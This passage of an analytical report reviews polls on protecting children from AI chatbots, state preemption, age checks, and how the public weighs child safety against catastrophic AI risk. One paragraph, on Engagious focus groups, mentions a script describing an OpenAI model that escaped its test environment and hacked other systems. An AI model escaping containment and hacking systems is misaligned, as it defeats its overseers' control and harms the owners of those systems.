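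The institute nonetheless concluded that voters "clearly do not want Congress blocking states". But if the two samples are comparable, most supporters of preemption still put children first, since 31 percent supported preemption and only 10 percent made it the priority. Some of them may want a single strict national law. In the same YouGov survey, 75 percent of adults wanted more regulation of AI and 4 percent wanted less.

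A May 2025 poll shows the effect of wording within a single sample. Common Sense Media and Echelon Insights surveyed 1,022 voters just after the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Common Sense Media was campaigning against that provision. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (Common Sense Media, 2025) reports that 59 percent opposed including the provision in the bill, rising to 70 percent when the question added that blocking state laws could roll back protections for children. Eighty-one percent agreed with a statement that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". An approach focused on protecting children online was preferred by 86 percent, and one that generally avoids regulation for the sake of growth by 7 percent.

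The 59 percent figure is the most useful of the four because it comes from the question that asked most plainly about the provision. Republicans also opposed the provision, by 50 percent to 31. Overall opposition was 19 points higher than YouGov found a year later. This may be because a ten-year ban attached to a budget bill is less popular than preemption in general, and because the Common Sense respondents were voters, who may follow politics more closely than other adults.

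Sponsors sceptical of a measure can also frame a poll to suit them. In its *Interested Parties Memo PPI App Store Age Verification Survey* (2025), the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, said that parents reject age checks by app stores "as a comprehensive solution". Few single measures would be a comprehensive solution, and a parent who thinks an age check at download is not enough might still want one.

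### Costs, enforcement and alternatives

Support for a restriction can fall when a survey question mentions what enforcing it would involve. In Ipsos' *2 in 3 support social media ban for under-16s* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 1,082 British adults, 69 percent supported a law requiring social media companies to use age verification to keep out under-16s. Support fell to 50 percent if everyone in the country had to upload an identity document or credit card, and to 48 percent if the law meant banning virtual private networks, which people can use to get around national restrictions. Support rose from 69 to 80 percent if the law also kept under-18s away from romantic or role-play chatbots.

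The 19-point drop matters for the GUARD Act, which would require adults to prove their age to use an AI companion. Savanta's question to British parents had the opposite slant. When asked whether adults should complete age checks more often "if it means children are safer online", 81 percent agreed, but the wording implied that the checks work and didn't explain what they involve.

Many supporters of a ban doubt that companies could enforce it. In Leger's poll, 60 percent of Canadians were not confident that platforms could introduce effective age checks, while 31 percent were. Since 69 percent supported the chatbot ban, at least 29 percent of respondents must have supported it while doubting the age checks. Among people aged 55 and over, who were the most likely to support a ban and the most doubtful, at least 46 percent held both views. People who held both views may think an imperfect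 ban is better than none, or they may be expressing disapproval more than choosing a policy.

Support for a ban also appears lower when people can choose an alternative. Seventy-six percent of British parents in Savanta's panel agreed that social media should have a minimum age of at least 16. When they ranked several approaches, only 16 percent put a blanket ban first, compared with 44 percent for a minimum age for the riskiest functions and 31 percent for time limits. IPPR, a British think tank that wants a ban, published a YouGov poll in which 44 percent of the public preferred a ban and 39 percent preferred tighter regulation. Both polls were about social media, but they suggest that Leger's 69 percent would have been lower if respondents could have chosen safer chatbots instead.

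Ambrose argues for such alternatives in his August 2026 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. He thinks legislators are copying policies that already fail for social media. He says blanket bans cut children off from useful tools, while age checks for everyone inconvenience adults and force companies to collect more personal data. He wants Congress to require a "child flag" in device operating systems. A parent would switch it on once, and apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for it and block the child. He also favours parental controls and rules for conversations in which a child mentions suicide.

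Opinion polls cannot settle Ambrose's argument about whether bans work. His concern about data is widely shared. In the Common Sense survey on age checks, 86 percent of adults worried that companies would sell or share children's age information. But his proposal relies on parents to switch on the flag, and many parents do not know that their children use chatbots. Some of the measures he advises against are popular. He warns against relying on warning labels, for example, but 86 percent of parents in the National Parents Union survey wanted pop-up warnings.

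Support for restrictions persists despite these objections. Half of British adults still backed the social media law when it required everyone to upload identification. YouGov, Echelon, Leger, Savanta and Ipsos, whose clients include governments as well as campaigners, have all found majorities for restrictions. In the United States, support differs little by party. Eighty percent of Republican-leaning and 81 percent of Democratic-leaning parents wanted permission rules for chatbots, and in Pew's survey 59 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats supported the social media ban.

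Support for age checks on social media also rose, from 71 percent in 2023 to 78 percent in 2026, in Pew Research Center polls that asked the same question both years. Opposition barely changed, from 11 to 10 percent, while the share who were not sure fell from 18 to 12 percent.

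## Whether the public puts child safety above catastrophic AI risk

Large majorities want the law to protect children from chatbots, but that does not show they put child safety above catastrophic risk. In the Institute for Family Studies question where 90 percent chose protecting children, the alternative was preemption, not preventing human extinction. Other evidence suggests Americans worry more about children than about extinction. The most direct comparison comes from an October 2025 test of campaign messages.

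Pollsters can ask people how concerned they are about each risk separately, make them choose between risks, or ask how important AI is compared with other political issues (its "salience"). One person's answers can differ widely across these measures. For example, a father may be very concerned about both chatbots harming children and AI causing human extinction, choose chatbots when he has to pick one, and base his vote on grocery prices.

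### Concern about each risk on its own

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". The table combines those who were very concerned with those who were somewhat concerned.

| Survey dates | Concerned |
|---|---|
| November 27 – December 3, 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 43% |
| March 31 – April 2, 2026 | 45% |

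The first figure comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, the next two from YouGov (2025) and the last from YouGov's *AI* (2026). The 9-point rise since late 2024 is more than chance would normally produce in surveys of about 1,100 people. An earlier YouGov poll of 20,810 adults had already found 46 percent concerned, so the rise did not take concern to a new high. At least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people at the time. In the 2026 survey, only 18 percent were very concerned about AI ending humanity, and another 18 percent were not sure.

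YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) surveyed 2,177 adults in February and March about their concerns for children and about human extinction, although it asked about technology in general. Seventy-nine percent were concerned about technology's effects on children's development, including 50 percent who were very concerned. Forty-one percent were concerned that a technology would end the human race, including 14 percent who were very concerned.

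If 79 percent of adults worry about children and 41 percent about extinction, between 20 and 41 percent worry about both. At least 36 percent (50 minus 14) were very concerned about children's development but not very concerned about extinction, while at most 14 percent were the other way round. These figures are approximate because YouGov asked only a random subset of respondents about children. Phones and social media probably also account for much of the worry about children.

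Catastrophe looks like a more common worry when polls describe it in milder terms. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60 percent of respondents in various polls, including the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, were concerned about losing control of AI. In the same survey, where people rated each worry separately, similar shares were concerned about AI disrupting relationships (60 percent) and about its effect on jobs (57 percent).

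People may express little concern about extinction because they think it unlikely rather than unimportant. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) asked about likelihood and impact separately. Their 4,800 American respondents rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, but rated the impact of the two about equally. Extinction would be far worse than biased software by almost any standard, so some respondents probably did not use the impact scale to compare total harm.

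Many surveys cannot be used to compare the two concerns because they omit one of them. In its 2026 survey on AI, YouGov asked about extinction and 15 other possible harms, from deepfakes to job losses, but none was specifically about children. Clearer Thinking, which publishes research on decision-making, asked 403 people about 16 concerns in October 2025. The list included the suffering of AI systems but, as Clearer Thinking acknowledged, not children's access to inappropriate content.

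The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about children but not about catastrophe. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it surveyed 1,320 adults from a probability-based panel in June and July. Sixty-one percent expected AI to harm children's safety online over the next ten years, and 11 percent expected it to help. More people expected harm to privacy (69 percent), and nearly as many expected harm to jobs (58 percent). Across this survey and one in the spring, the centre asked about 13 areas, including utility bills and competition with China.

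Both Democrats and Republicans hold these worries, though Democrats are more likely to. In the Annenberg survey, 66 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm children's safety online. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* shows the same 9-point gap on technology ending the human race, which worried 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans.

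### Choosing between campaign messages

Trippenbach and colleagues avoided the problem of overlapping worries by making people choose between messages about AI, using best-worst scaling (also called maximum difference scaling). On October 20 and 21, 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans from five online panels to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

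The survey used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. Respondents saw each message about three times on average, and each message appeared about 3,500 times across the survey.

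The simplest way to score a message is to subtract its "worst" picks from its "best" picks and divide by the number of times it appeared:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{best} - \text{worst}}{\text{times shown}}$$

Suppose that four messages appeared together 100 times, with these invented results:

| Message about | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
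| Children | 35 | 10 | +0.25 |
| Weapons | 15 | 30 | −0.15 |
| Existential risk | 10 | 50 | −0.40 |

The scores add up to zero because every "best" pick comes with a "worst" pick. They show only how persuasive the messages are relative to one another, so the lowest-scoring of the four could still be persuasive.

In the real test, messages about jobs ranked first, those about children second and those about existential risk last. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality and mental health did worse. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores of any theme. Messages about children also ranked second among non-parents.

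This is the best available evidence that child safety moves Americans more than extinction does. But catastrophic risks didn't all rank below everyday ones. The theme of an attack with weapons of mass destruction, which could also cause mass death, beat two of the everyday themes, though Trippenbach and colleagues suspected that world events had raised its score.

The test also shows that people can rank risks very differently when they choose between them than when they rate each one separately. About as many people had been worried about loss of control as about jobs, yet the existential messages lost by a wide margin to those about jobs. The two results come from different questions and partly from different countries, but experts' answers can differ in a similar way. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 AI experts, the risk of overreliance on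 AI and unsafe use ranked 20th of 24 by severity but 8th when experts picked their top three concerns. Part of that difference may come from who answered, since experts rated severity only for risks in their own field.

People may act on a message about one risk even if they consider another risk more important. For example, someone could think extinction matters most but doubt that a petition would prevent it. Similarly, Trippenbach and colleagues found that focus group participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw a threat to their own job as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

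Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could also lower a theme's average. This happened to mental health, where one message was written in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. The low score is therefore weak evidence that people care little about mental health. The theme also overlaps with child safety, since the best-known cases of chatbots linked to suicide involve teenagers. The survey took place two months after the Raine lawsuit, and focus group participants repeatedly brought up the Raine and Setzer cases.

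The researchers have a stake in the subject. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and they use the results to argue that campaigns should begin with everyday harms. But they also want governments to reduce the risk of extinction, so they had no obvious reason to make the existential messages fail.

Events since then may have made warnings of catastrophe more persuasive. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which participants recorded their reactions while listening to a script. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment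 and hacked other systems. The incident involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Few participants had heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that the story had made catastrophic risk plausible to people who had dismissed it as scaremongering.

Focus groups are too small to measure national opinion, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds. The August version, for example, included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants also did not have to choose between preventing catastrophe and protecting children. The successful script began with present problems, including harm to children, and covered catastrophe later.

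### Where AI ranks among political issues

Few voters treat AI as a leading issue, even when they think it could kill everyone. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an American magazine, from May 29 to June 3. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues.

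Twenty-five percent of voters expected extinction but did not name AI as a top issue, while about 2 percent expected extinction and did name AI. So about 7 percent of those who expected extinction named AI, compared with about 5 percent (4 in 73) of everyone else. Rounding makes these estimates rough, but expecting extinction seems to have made voters hardly any more likely to treat AI as a priority.

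Voters who didn't name catastrophic AI risk may still care about it. Each could name only two issues, and someone struggling with rent may not choose a danger that seems years away. Jain argued that the threat stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. He compared this to the end of the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, which hurt Republicans more than earlier polling had suggested.

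The 6 percent figure cannot show how voters rank child safety either, because people who named AI may have been thinking of jobs, data centres, children or extinction. A parent worried about chatbots might also have named education or crime instead.

AI also ranked low in the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, behind war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey just before the November 2026 midterm elections, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

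Data centres, however, provoked strong opinions during the campaign. EconoTimes cited another poll in which 72 percent opposed an AI data centre in their community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported big majorities against them in exit polls. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent between its spring and summer surveys. But voters can firmly oppose a data centre and still base their vote on other issues.

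Google searches suggest that stories about children attract more attention than warnings of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues compared worldwide searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, even after prominent scientists and executives signed a statement on extinction risk in May 2023. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, during news coverage of the Raine case, and searches for "AI regulation" rose from almost nothing at about the same time. Trippenbach and colleagues caution that searches follow the news and may not predict lasting interest. People may also search for a shocking story without wanting a new law.

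### Whether the two concerns compete

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. If so, worry about catastrophe could reduce support for protecting children. In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the general argument in three experiments with 10,800 participants, most American and the rest British.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks, and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. All participants then rated several possible effects of AI. Because the assignment was random, any consistent difference between the groups should come from the headlines.

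The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Their ratings on a five-point scale were 0.28 points higher than those of the group that read nothing in the first experiment, and 0.25 points higher in the third. The headlines had no consistent effect on views of immediate harms. In the second experiment, they lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale but raised their rated likelihood by 0.36. In the third, both ratings were slightly higher than in the control group, but chance could easily explain the differences.

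The 0.42-point drop is the strongest evidence for distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if none of the effects existed, three or four tests on average would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. After they adjusted for the number of tests, the drop had a *p*-value of 0.051, just above the threshold. The drop did not recur in the larger third experiment. The published figures for that experiment imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, which is consistent with at most a small distraction effect.

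These results make it unlikely that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about children, but they do not test this directly. The harms Hoes and Gilardi name are bias, misinformation and job losses, and a handful of headlines is a much weaker influence than months of news coverage. The distraction argument also leaves out the reverse possibility, that stories about children might draw attention away from catastrophe.

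Trends in the YouGov surveys also give little sign that concerns about AI compete with each other. Between March and June 2025, concern about extinction rose by 6 points, and the shares who were very concerned about deepfakes and about dependence on technology each rose by 5. Over the following nine months, concern about extinction rose by 2 more points, and the share who were very concerned about AI worsening mental health rose from 35 to 43 percent. More negative views of AI in general could explain all of these increases. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the Zurich experiments, also argues that one concern about AI does not usually displace another.

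Child safety and catastrophic AI risk are more likely to compete for attention in institutions than in people's minds. A survey respondent can give both risks the highest rating, but a legislature has limited time and a regulator has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the Zurich experiments, which do not show how warnings of extinction affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

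How much the two causes compete depends on the law proposed. Barring minors from AI companions would do little to prevent a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability could address both kinds of harm, and that anger over teenage suicides could help bring about such rules. They admit this is uncertain, because campaigns may win only age limits or content warnings, which could calm the public without giving regulators the means to deal with larger dangers.

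Support for broader rules may not depend on fear of catastrophe. The Engagious focus groups discussed six policies, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for emergencies. In the first round, participants supported these policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks.
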